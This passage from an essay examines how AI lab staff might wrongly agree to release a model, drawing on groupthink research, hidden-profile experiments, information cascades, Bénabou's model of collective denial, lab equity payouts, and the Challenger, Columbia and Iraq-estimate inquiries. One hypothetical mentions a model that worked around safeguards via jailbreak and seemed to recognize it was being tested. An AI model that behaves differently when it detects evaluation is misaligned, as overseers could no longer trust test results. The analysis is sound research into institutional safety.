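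*The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999) studied company teams, a setting closer to a lab. It surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies about a crisis that each team had recently faced, and measured six of the eight symptoms of groupthink. The symptoms formed two clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalization, and teams with more of these reported more defects in their decisions (a correlation of 0.44). The second was the illusions of invulnerability and unanimity, together with belief in the team's morality, and teams with more of these reported fewer defects and better performance (0.47). The finding is tentative, because employees rated their own teams and the measure of the second cluster was unreliable. Still, it is a reason to look for pressure on dissenters rather than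 treat a lab's confidence and sense of mission as signs of groupthink in themselves.

Aldag and Fuller objected in 1993 that Janis built his groupthink model, a fixed sequence of causes, from a handful of famous failures, and that others had applied it to almost everything. The model also assumes that groups exist mainly to make good decisions, although leaders use them for other purposes, such as winning commitment to a plan. Aldag and Fuller criticized a study of the space shuttle Challenger that treated increasing signs of agreement before the launch as evidence of groupthink. Groups tend to converge as they approach a decision, even when they decide well.

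The evidence supports part of the chain. Leaders who announce a preference early tend to get fewer facts and options from their group, and poor procedures seem to have a similar effect. Defects in the process are also somewhat associated with bad results. Herek, Janis and Huth scored 19 international crises and found that those with more defects turned out worse for American interests. The claim that cohesion is necessary has little support, and the claims about stress have mixed support. The finding about leaders is probably the most useful one for a lab where the chief executive makes the final decision on a release.

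Robert Baron partly defended Janis in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005). He thought Janis described the symptoms well but was wrong to think that they needed such special conditions. Ordinary groups often silence dissent, overestimate their agreement and drift towards extreme positions, even when they consist of near-strangers with little at stake. Baron thought it was enough for members to identify with the group, sense which view it favours and feel unsure of their own judgment. This would explain why experiments that compare cohesive groups with looser ones find so little difference, as both would show the symptoms. But if most groups have the symptoms, finding them at a lab doesn't explain why a particular decision went wrong.

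Aldag quotes Janis as saying that "it does not suffice" to find a few symptoms of groupthink. An investigator must find practically all of them, along with the conditions that lead to groupthink and the defects in decision-making that result. Most people who apply the term to a company have not shown this.

### When each person holds a different piece

In a hidden profile, a group has enough information to find the best option, but no member has enough alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested this in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full information. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's merits and the rivals looked better. The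 members could have pooled what they knew by talking, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

Group discussion mostly repeats what everyone had already read, and the main reason is probability. Suppose that each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, because the chance that nobody mentions it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The discussion leaves members more confident in the preference they started with.

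People also argue for what they already prefer. Collins, in *Group decision making*, cites a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which the experimenters never saw a juror volunteer information against their preferred verdict.

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups with full information were eight times as likely to find the right answer as groups with a hidden profile. This evidence is much stronger than any for the full groupthink model, but most of it comes from experiments with prepared problems. Real colleagues can ask follow-up questions and may know who is likely to have the missing information.

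In a hypothetical release decision at a lab, four reviewers have all read a summary with three reassuring results. Each has also seen a different worrying result from their own team: a strange log, a weak safeguard, a jailbreak that worked twice, or a test that the model seemed to recognize. Each reviewer therefore knows of three reasons to release and only one to wait, although the group has four reasons to wait. If they discuss only the summary, all four can honestly vote to release. Labs divide testing among specialists and restrict access to sensitive results, so the conditions for a hidden profile are probably common there.

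### When people follow those who spoke first

An information cascade begins when people learn from others' choices and stop adding evidence of their own. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the theory in 1992. Collins explains in *Group deliberation* why following others is sensible for each person. If Jane has good judgment, her support for a project is evidence in its favour. But if Jane is wrong, she can lead the group into the same mistake.

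Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe to release. Each reviewer has one private piece of evidence, such as a test result, that is right 70% of the time. They give their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the reasons behind them. Reviewers whose evidence is evenly balanced toss a coin.

The first reviewer can only follow her own sign. If the second reviewer's sign agrees with her verdict, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two signs cancel out and he tosses the coin. That gives three possible results after two verdicts:

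- Both are right: (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) = 0.595
- Both are wrong: (0.3 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7 × ½) = 0.195
- They disagree: 2 × (0.7 × 0.3 × ½) = 0.21

If the first two reviewers agree, the third should join them whatever her own sign, because their combined verdicts outweigh it. The fourth then learns nothing from the third's verdict, so she and everyone after her should join too. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the third reviewer starts afresh. This repeats with each new pair until one pair agrees, and the chance that this pair is wrong is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

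One reviewer working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a long line of reviewers does hardly any better than one.

If 21 reviewers instead vote at the same moment, each following their own sign, the majority is wrong only when at least 11 of them have misleading signs. The chance that exactly *k* do is C(21, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(21−*k*), where C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 21. Adding this up from *k* = 11 to *k* = 21 gives a 2.6% chance that the majority is wrong. The only difference between the two cases is that here nobody hears anyone else before voting.

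Both figures depend on the assumptions. If reviewers with balanced evidence always trust their own sign instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls to about 16%. If reviewers give their reasons as well as their verdicts, later speakers can weigh all the evidence, and a cascade need not start. The 3% figure holds only if the signs are independent. Reviewers who rely on the same flawed test or the same few essays can all be wrong together, and a secret ballot won't prevent that.

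Cascades should also be fragile. A wrong cascade may rest on the evidence of only two people, and if the others understand this, modest public evidence can reverse it. Groupthink should be much harder to reverse, because the group's members explain warnings away.

### What an observer would need to see

A unanimous meeting looks much the same under all three mechanisms. To tell them apart, an observer would need a record of what each person privately thought before and after the meeting, what they said in it, and which relevant facts they knew. The table shows the typical pattern for a group that wrongly agrees to release a model.

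| | Private views before | Private views after | What stayed out of the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink, with doubts held back | Mixed | Still mixed | Objections that members chose not to raise |
| Hidden profile | Mostly for release | For release | Worrying facts that only one person knew |
| Information cascade | Mixed | For release | The evidence of those who spoke later |

The table has a serious gap because it doesn't distinguish a cascade from the kind of groupthink that interested Janis most. In that kind, members convince themselves, so their private views afterwards would also favour release. To tell the two apart, the observer could give the same evidence to a second group and have its members speak in a different order. If the decision often changes with the first speakers, that points to a cascade. The observer could also show the original group a new warning. People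 in a cascade are likely to take it seriously, while people in groupthink are likely to look for reasons to dismiss it. However, staff with money at stake might also dismiss it, even without any wish for harmony, a possibility that the economist Roland Bénabou has modelled.

Asking people why they agreed would help less. "I trusted her judgment" suggests a cascade and "I didn't want to hold everyone up" suggests groupthink, but people may not know their own reasons, and they may give the first answer because it is more flattering.

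The right remedy depends on the mechanism. A private vote before discussion would protect a lab against a cascade and bring out doubts that people were holding back. It would not help with a hidden profile, because every reviewer would sincerely vote for release. In that case, the lab would need each reviewer to list what they know that the others may not, before anyone says what they would decide.

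## How money and dependence on colleagues bend beliefs about risk

Lab employees often own shares in the company whose risks they are judging, and much of what happens to them depends on what their colleagues do. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), Roland Bénabou showed how these two facts could lead a whole group to ignore bad news that every member had seen. His model doesn't assume that members want harmony, and it excludes hidden profiles and cascades because everyone receives the same news, leaving no private evidence for others to infer.

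### A model of shared denial

A group works on a joint project. Everyone sees the same signal about whether the project is a good one. Each person then decides whether to work on it, and spends some time looking forward to the result or dreading it. Finally the project pays off, and person *i* receives

Uᵢ = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e]

- **θ** is the value of the project, which is θH after good news and θL after bad news. If θL is negative, people who carry on after bad news do damage.
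- **eᵢ** is the person's own effort, either 1 (work) or 0 (stop).
- **e** is the average effort of everyone else.
- **α** is the weight of the person's own effort in the payoff, and 1 − α is the weight of their colleagues' effort.

Working lowers a person's utility by c. Feelings about the future also count, with weight s, so someone who expects a good payoff enjoys it in advance. Later payoffs count for less unless the discount rate, δ, equals 1.

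A realist accepts bad news and stops working, while a denier ignores it, explains it away or forgets it, and keeps working. People need not choose between these responses consciously. Denial gives the person pleasant hope for a while, but it causes mental strain, M, wastes effort and leads to a worse result.

Bénabou's main result is that denial spreads when other people's denial hurts you. If θL, the return on effort in the bad state, is negative, colleagues who press on make a bad situation worse, which makes the truth more painful and gives you more reason to avoid it. A bank that keeps buying bad mortgages is an example. If θL is positive, your colleagues' optimism improves your situation and makes the bad news easier to accept, as may happen in a sports team that refuses to believe it is losing.

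### A worked case

Suppose δ = 1, s = 1, α = 0.5, c = 1, θH = 4 and θL = −2. The news is bad, and anyone who denies it later remembers it as good and fully believes that memory. Let e be 1 if the others deny the news and 0 if they don't.

A denier looks forward to a payoff of 4, while a realist dreads the damage that colleagues will do, which is 0.5 × 2 × e, or e. Denial therefore improves a person's feelings by 4 + e. But the denier loses 1 through effort, another 1 through the damage that effort does, and M, the mental cost of denial. The colleagues' damage itself affects realists and deniers equally, so it cancels out. The net gain from denial is 4 + e − 1 − 1 − M, or 2 + e − M.

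With M = 2.5, the total payoffs are:

| | Colleagues are realists | Colleagues deny |
|---|---|---|
| You are a realist | 0 | −2 |
| You deny | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Each member does best by matching the rest of the group, whether the others face the truth or deny it. Two identical groups could therefore get the same news and settle on opposite beliefs. Everyone in the group in denial is worse off, but no member can gain by facing the truth alone.

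The result here depends on deniers trusting their memories. In Bénabou's standard version, people know that they tend to forget bad news, so they partly distrust a rosy memory. With the same numbers, shared denial then survives only if the initial chance of good news was at least 92%. A group that started with strong reasons for optimism is more at risk than one that always expected trouble.

Bénabou expects collective denial in real organizations mainly where a new and complex technology is usually profitable but has a small chance of causing disaster, and where people cannot easily leave because their skills, reputations or savings are tied to the project. AI labs fit this description well. If the feared disaster is global, employees can't escape it even by resigning.

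Beliefs also spread down a hierarchy. Workers may lose their jobs if their manager invests too optimistically, while a worker's overoptimism does the manager little harm. When this difference is large enough, the manager's own preferences alone determine whether the manager is realistic or in denial, and the workers adopt the same attitude. A chief executive's view of risk might therefore become the staff's view for this reason as well as because the executive controls their careers. Once the staff share a manager's denial, anyone who brings up the bad news again may be unwelcome, even though the whole group would have gained from agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters.

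### Evidence that stakes change beliefs

The model shows that collective denial is possible among people who respond sensibly to their own incentives. Bénabou cites several experiments on whether people really bend their beliefs this way. In two of them, by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, people received several rounds of information about how they ranked on an IQ test, and in Eil and Rao's also on physical attractiveness. They could earn money by stating their beliefs accurately. In both, they adjusted too little to bad news and more accurately to good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact score. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned ranks at random, so it seems to require news that people care about.

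Money can have a similar effect. Mayraz told some participants that they would later buy at an unknown price and others that they would sell at that price. Their predictions of the price varied with what they stood to gain, even though he paid them for accuracy. Outside the laboratory, Choi and Lou found that mutual fund managers traded more boldly after a good year but didn't pull back after a bad one. Both studies support the assumption that people protect hopeful beliefs, but they look at individuals and don't test whether denial spreads through a group.

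*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) came closer to studying a real organization. It examined whether the people who packaged and traded American mortgages had seen the housing crash coming. It used their own home purchases as evidence, because an employee who privately expected a crash might still sell bad mortgages for the bonus but would have little reason to buy an extra house. The researchers picked 400 mid-level managers, mostly at random, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. They looked up the managers' home purchases in public records and compared them with those of 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law.

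The managers were no quicker than the others to sell homes before the crash. In 2005, near the peak, they made 12.1 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjustments for age and for owning several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers could have been due to chance. Over the whole decade, the managers' housing investments did significantly worse than those of both groups.

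This is good evidence that most of them did not secretly expect a crash, but weaker evidence of wishful thinking. The managers' incomes had risen sharply during the boom, and Cheng and colleagues could not see whether they had hedged elsewhere. The study also can't show why they missed the danger, and someone with no stake might have missed it too. For AI labs, the most useful lesson is that insiders with the best information and a lot of their own money at risk can still be sincerely wrong.

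### What lab employees stand to lose

Labs pay many of their staff partly in shares that vest, meaning employees earn them over several years and lose the rest if they leave early. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's base salaries at the end of 2023 typically started at $300,000 and came with equity worth $2 million over four years. If that equity vests evenly, an employee who resigns after one year gives up $1.5 million.

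The sums have grown since then. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Only staff who had held their shares for two years could sell. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had bought back another $7 billion of shares from employees that year. At Anthropic, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) puts the holdings of the seven cofounders alone at about $200 billion.

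These sales make the effect of money harder to predict. Unvested shares tie an employee's future to the company, which the model implies makes denial more tempting. Selling shares has the opposite effect, since a person with $8 million in the bank can more easily accept bad news, or quit over it. If so, denial should be most tempting to people who have been at a lab for a year or two, and less tempting to veterans who have cashed out. The most sought-after researchers are another exception. Curi reports that competition for them has pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and won them favourable vesting schedules, which gives them great leverage over their employers.

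Some employees do face bad news about their shares. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he had concluded that the labs were hugely overvalued, though he still holds $700,000 of equity, according to *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026). In *AI bubble fears hit OpenAI, Anthropic employees* (The News International, 2026), wealth advisers say that clients at the labs ask in nearly every meeting how a bubble would affect their money, and that many are spreading their investments. People who see a wealth adviser may worry more about money than their colleagues do, but spreading investments is almost the reverse of what the mortgage managers did with their houses. Doubts about the share price also differ from doubts about safety, because someone who thinks AI is overrated may expect the shares to fall and see little danger in the technology.

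### The staff letter of November 2023

People often cite the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023 as proof that money decides what lab staff will support. The board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within days.

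At the time, investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. They had not yet sent the money, and the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without him. One employee later told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. According to Sohail's summary of those interviews, the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that Microsoft would make up for the lost equity.

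Employees may also have had other reasons to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, has said employees were told they could either bring him back or see the company destroyed. She agreed that the share sale mattered, but in the interview covered by Zeff (2024), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*, she put more emphasis on fear. She said staff had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were "really afraid of what might happen to them". Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. The number of signatures rose from more than 500 to 747 in a day, so the last people to sign knew that nearly all their colleagues had signed, and anyone who held out would be easy to notice.

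In the letter, the employees gave a more principled reason. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", according to the text obtained by Fox Business in *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. The firing had surprised the staff, and an employee with no shares could reasonably have objected to directors who put the company at risk without a convincing explanation.

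Any of these motives would lead an employee to sign the letter, and because only 23 people didn't sign, there is hardly anyone to compare the signers with. The interviews do suggest that money influenced some of them. But an employee who doubts Altman and signs anyway to protect his shares has not deceived himself. Money changed his action without changing his belief, unlike in Bénabou's model.

It is also unclear whether the signers were judging AI risk. People with knowledge of the dispute told the South China Morning Post that Altman had clashed with directors over how fast to develop AI and how to limit its harms. Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. But Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, cited a law firm's review that found the firing was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The letter is therefore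 good evidence that employees will act together when their company's survival is in doubt, but it is poor evidence that their shares made them think AI was safer.

### Whether warnings are good marketing

Some critics of the industry think the incentives encourage labs to overstate risk instead. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilization implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors, customers and ambitious recruits. Alarm can also lead to regulation that large labs can afford to comply with and small competitors can't. Inside a lab, a safety team's budget and standing depend on there being something to worry about, and any employee may enjoy believing that their work will decide the future of humanity.

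These incentives are real, but they explain some warnings better than others. Marketing would favour general warnings about future models, approved by executives. It is a poor explanation for the many warnings that have embarrassed the company or disrupted its plans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized, Curi reports. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind such a retreat. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. More than 1,000 people backed a petition called "pacing the frontier", which Curi lists among the letters that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

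Executives may still use alarm to their advantage. According to Curi's sources, companies that saw some regulation as inevitable concentrated on making the rules as favourable as possible. That would explain an official statement in support of a bill, but not why a researcher would publicly criticize the employer whose shares make up most of their wealth.

The outspoken staff are also strong evidence against the simplest form of the opposite charge, that owning shares stops people from seeing danger. Many of them have a great deal to lose and still say the risk is high. But they are not a representative sample. Star researchers whom every rival wants to hire risk little by speaking out, and 1,000 signatories are a minority of the workforce.

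Money may also affect a different part of the risk narrative. An employee who believes that AI could kill everyone, but wants to keep the job and the shares, can accept the race argument instead of denying the danger. In Bénabou's model, θ measures the value of carrying on compared with the alternative. If stopping would make things worse, carrying on can be worthwhile even after bad news, and θL becomes positive. With θL at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the gain from denial is 3.25 − 0.25e − M, so the truth is now slightly easier to face when colleagues press on. Such an employee could therefore talk openly about catastrophe while continuing to build the technology, as many do.

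The race argument may be correct even though it is convenient. But if money bends beliefs at the labs, the effect is more likely to show up in what staff say about rivals than in their estimates of the danger. Researchers could look for the effect by asking the same people about both topics before they join, while most of their shares are unvested, and after they have sold the shares.

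## What inquiries into Challenger, Columbia and the Iraq weapons estimate found

Outsiders can rarely watch an AI lab form its view of a danger. Three American failures left a much fuller record, because official investigators could read internal papers and question the people involved. These were the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle accidents and an intelligence estimate that credited Iraq with weapons it did not have. The records only partly support the common explanation that groupthink caused all three.

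### Challenger and the call the night before

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each such joint. Tests suggested that the backup would reliably hold only in the first 0.17 seconds after ignition, so the primary ring had to move into place quickly, but cold rubber is stiff and moves slowly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to shoving a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

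The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and soot had got past the primary ring on that flight. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers in Utah joined a telephone conference with NASA staff in Florida and Alabama. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

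NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. The engineers' case was also weakened because a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too, and because Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

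Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

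Reinartz had already decided not to involve the two officials above him who were responsible for the launch. William Lucas, who headed the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, heard at 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. The Presidential Commission called the decision to launch flawed and thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

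Better use of the data already available would have helped the engineers. The people on the call compared two damaged flights, one cold and one warm, and some of them concluded that temperature didn't matter. The Presidential Commission later looked at all 24 previous launches. Four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer had damaged O-rings or leaked soot, as did all three colder launches. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the three coldest launches would all be among the seven with problems is C(7, 3) / C(24, 3) = 35 / 2,024, or less than 2%.

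### How damage became normal

The call shows several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Managers pressured dissenters, silence passed for agreement, and Reinartz didn't tell his superiors about the argument. But the people on the line worked for a contractor and its customer, were in three different states, and had argued openly for about two hours. Boisjoly stayed quiet at the end because, he testified, managers had a right to decide once they had heard the engineers and he had already done all he could, not because he wanted to preserve harmony.

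The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules. Reviewers there routinely attacked engineering claims and demanded numbers, so Hardy and Mulloy were behaving much as usual. NASA had no formal launch limit for the temperature of the joint, which allowed Mulloy to treat the dispute as a matter for his own level. In Vaughan's view, the serious mistake had happened gradually over the previous years, as engineers and managers came to accept damage that the design did not allow. She called this the normalization of deviance. It works roughly like this:

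1. A part does something that its design rules out.
2. Engineers treat this as a danger and investigate.
3. They find a technical reason why flying is still safe, such as a test that shows a margin.
4. Managers accept the reason in a formal review, and damage of that size becomes something they expect.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, which seems to prove them right. When slightly worse damage appears, they compare it with what they have already accepted and no longer with the original design.

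This happened several times with the O-rings. Hot gas first eroded a primary ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Thiokol's tests showed that a ring with a 0.125-inch cut would still seal, so smaller erosion came to look safe. In December 1982 NASA classed the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and kept flying. In 1985, inspectors found a joint in which the primary ring had failed and the backup had begun to erode. NASA responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying that a manager can waive, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Even Boisjoly had accepted some of this reasoning. He testified that tests of the backup ring had been his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

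Vaughan's account explains more of the record than groupthink does, though not all of it. Boisjoly testified that contractors usually had to prove that a launch was safe, but on this call they had to prove it was unsafe. Lund agreed, telling the commissioners, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He had not noticed the reversal until days later. Mulloy instead thought Thiokol had departed from normal practice by inventing a limit overnight. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA had played down the joint's problems in management briefings as they grew worse. People seldom report a problem they consider settled, so if managers sincerely accepted the risk, that would explain part of this. But they might also have played the problems down because they knew bad news would delay flights.

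### Columbia and the missing photographs

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing, and engineers spotted the strike on video the next day. They tried three times to get images of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have supplied. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort after she asked who needed the images and found nobody with a formal requirement for them. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible but never sent it. According to *Self evaluation tool*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, NASA made no formal effort to check the shuttle before it returned. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

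The engineers were in much the same position as Thiokol's had been. They had to show that the damage was dangerous before they could get the pictures they needed to show how bad it was.

Losing foam had also become normal. NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but foam had been coming off since the first flight in 1981, and technicians were used to repairing the heat-resistant tiles afterwards. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers allowed two more flights before anyone had solved the problem, and the second was Columbia's.

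The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. The board criticized NASA for relying on past success instead of sound engineering, for barriers that stifled professional disagreement, and for an informal chain of command outside the official one. It also found that NASA's reforms after 1986 had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident.

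Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its support does not independently confirm her theory. The accident is better evidence, because she had published the theory seven years earlier. It is less certain that photographs would have saved the crew. Investigators thought NASA might have been able to rescue them with another shuttle, at considerable risk.

### Why a lucky escape makes people bolder

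Both shuttle programmes had many near misses, flights that could have ended in disaster but for luck. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested how people respond to such events. In the first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Students rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and so did NASA employees and contractors. Both groups rated the manager significantly differently after a failure.

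In one study of what people do after a near miss, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to the experiment's online supplement. That group chose the riskier course more often. Its members felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from quick associations, and people associate a near miss with success, while a statistical estimate comes from applying rules.

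It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a mission that didn't fail, but it is a mistake to count a near miss as an ordinary success. In an invented example, a new joint is equally likely to be sound or weak. A sound joint has a near miss on 5% of flights and fails on 1%, while a weak joint has a near miss on 30% and fails on 10%. The first flight is a near miss.

| | Chance that the joint is weak | Chance that the next flight fails |
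|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight | 50% | 5.5% |
| After the flight, filed as a near miss | 86% | 8.7% |
| After the flight, filed only as "did not fail" | 48% | 5.3% |

The 86% is 30 / (30 + 5), which compares how often each kind of joint has a near miss. An engineer who records only that the shuttle came back compares 90% with 99% instead and gets 90 / (90 + 99), or 48%. The flight therefore makes this engineer slightly less worried, while an engineer who records the near miss becomes more worried.

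The experiments used short written tasks, and their participants had no careers or lives at stake, so they cannot show how large the effect is in a real programme. But the NASA staff who took part made the same mistake as the students, which suggests that professional experience isn't much protection. Framing may help a little, because in later experiments, messages that stressed accountability, caution or the project's importance made both business students and NASA managers examine near misses more critically.

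### The Iraq estimate

American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake to NASA's managers in October 2002, when they overestimated a danger. Their joint National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Officials wrote and approved the text in about three weeks. The United States invaded Iraq the following March, and searches afterwards found no stockpiles of these weapons and no active nuclear programme.

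The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the analysts' firm knowledge dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They knew that Iraq had once had weapons programmes, had lied about them, and was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses. After United Nations inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons.

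Several experts doubted parts of the case. Analysts had argued since the spring of 2001 about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets, and international inspectors who returned in late 2002 found that the evidence fitted this explanation. The CIA dismissed that evidence as Iraqi deception. It had also tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy's nuclear experts. A CIA analyst told the Senate staff, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The director of central intelligence said he had not known about the dispute until the estimate was being drafted, more than a year after the dispute began.

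Nobody sent the draft of the Iraq weapons estimate to outside reviewers. A senior official explained that they would only have been an "amen chorus", because no one held a different view. But intelligence officers in the field had been told to find out where the weapons were and how many there were, not whether Iraq had them. Analysts tended to assume that sources who denied the weapons existed were lying or ignorant.

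The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also described a fault it called layering, in which analysts base a judgment on earlier judgments and leave out the doubts attached to them. The estimate claimed that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have as much as 500 tons. That claim rested largely on a belief that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which rested largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck. Suppose each of three steps had a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was. With no other evidence, the conclusion would have only a 34% chance of being right (0.7³), but an analyst who looked only at the last step would put it at 70%.

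The senators concluded that the agencies suffered from groupthink, a shared presumption so strong that nobody used the standard methods for challenging it, such as devil's advocates. This stretches Janis's term, which he applied to small, close groups, because these were rival agencies that argued about the tubes for more than a year. Some of the failure looks more like a hidden profile, because the CIA kept its doubts about key sources from most biological weapons analysts at other agencies.

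Senators from both parties endorsed the report's conclusions, including its finding of no evidence of political pressure on the analysts' judgments. But in statements collected in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), the committee's vice chairman, John D. Rockefeller IV, said members disagreed about whether the administration had pushed analysts towards set conclusions. They had left the question of how officials exaggerated the intelligence for a later inquiry.

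In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had consulted for the CIA, partly defended the analysts. He agreed that they made significant errors, but argued that better work would have made them less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He thought critics were inferring a bad process from a wrong answer. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, he found the agencies' interpretation of Saddam Hussein "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives". Saddam had hidden weapons before and was still obstructing inspectors, which suggested that he had something to hide.

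The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and Jervis disagree less than the word "groupthink" suggests. The committee called it reasonable to think that Iraq had kept some of its old weapons, and mainly objected that the estimate presented this as knowledge. Jervis's defence of the estimate is weaker on the nuclear programme, because all the equipment cited as evidence had ordinary uses and no report linked it to a suspected nuclear site. Better analysis might have changed the estimate's conclusion about the programme as well as its confidence, though Jervis doubted that it would have changed the decision to invade.

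### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters to AI. It argues that people usually knew about the hazards before such accidents, but organizations failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. It also argues that the same preconditions exist across the technology industry: cultures that discourage bad news, constant rush, weak internal controls and faith in technical fixes.

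Kroll and colleagues' main technical point is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who run it, while most tests of AI examine only a component. One of their examples is Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had worked well in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody had explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A lab could make a similar mistake by relying on a model's good behaviour in tests or on an earlier model's record. They recommend senior safety posts, rewards for habitual critics, and serious self-examination after near misses.

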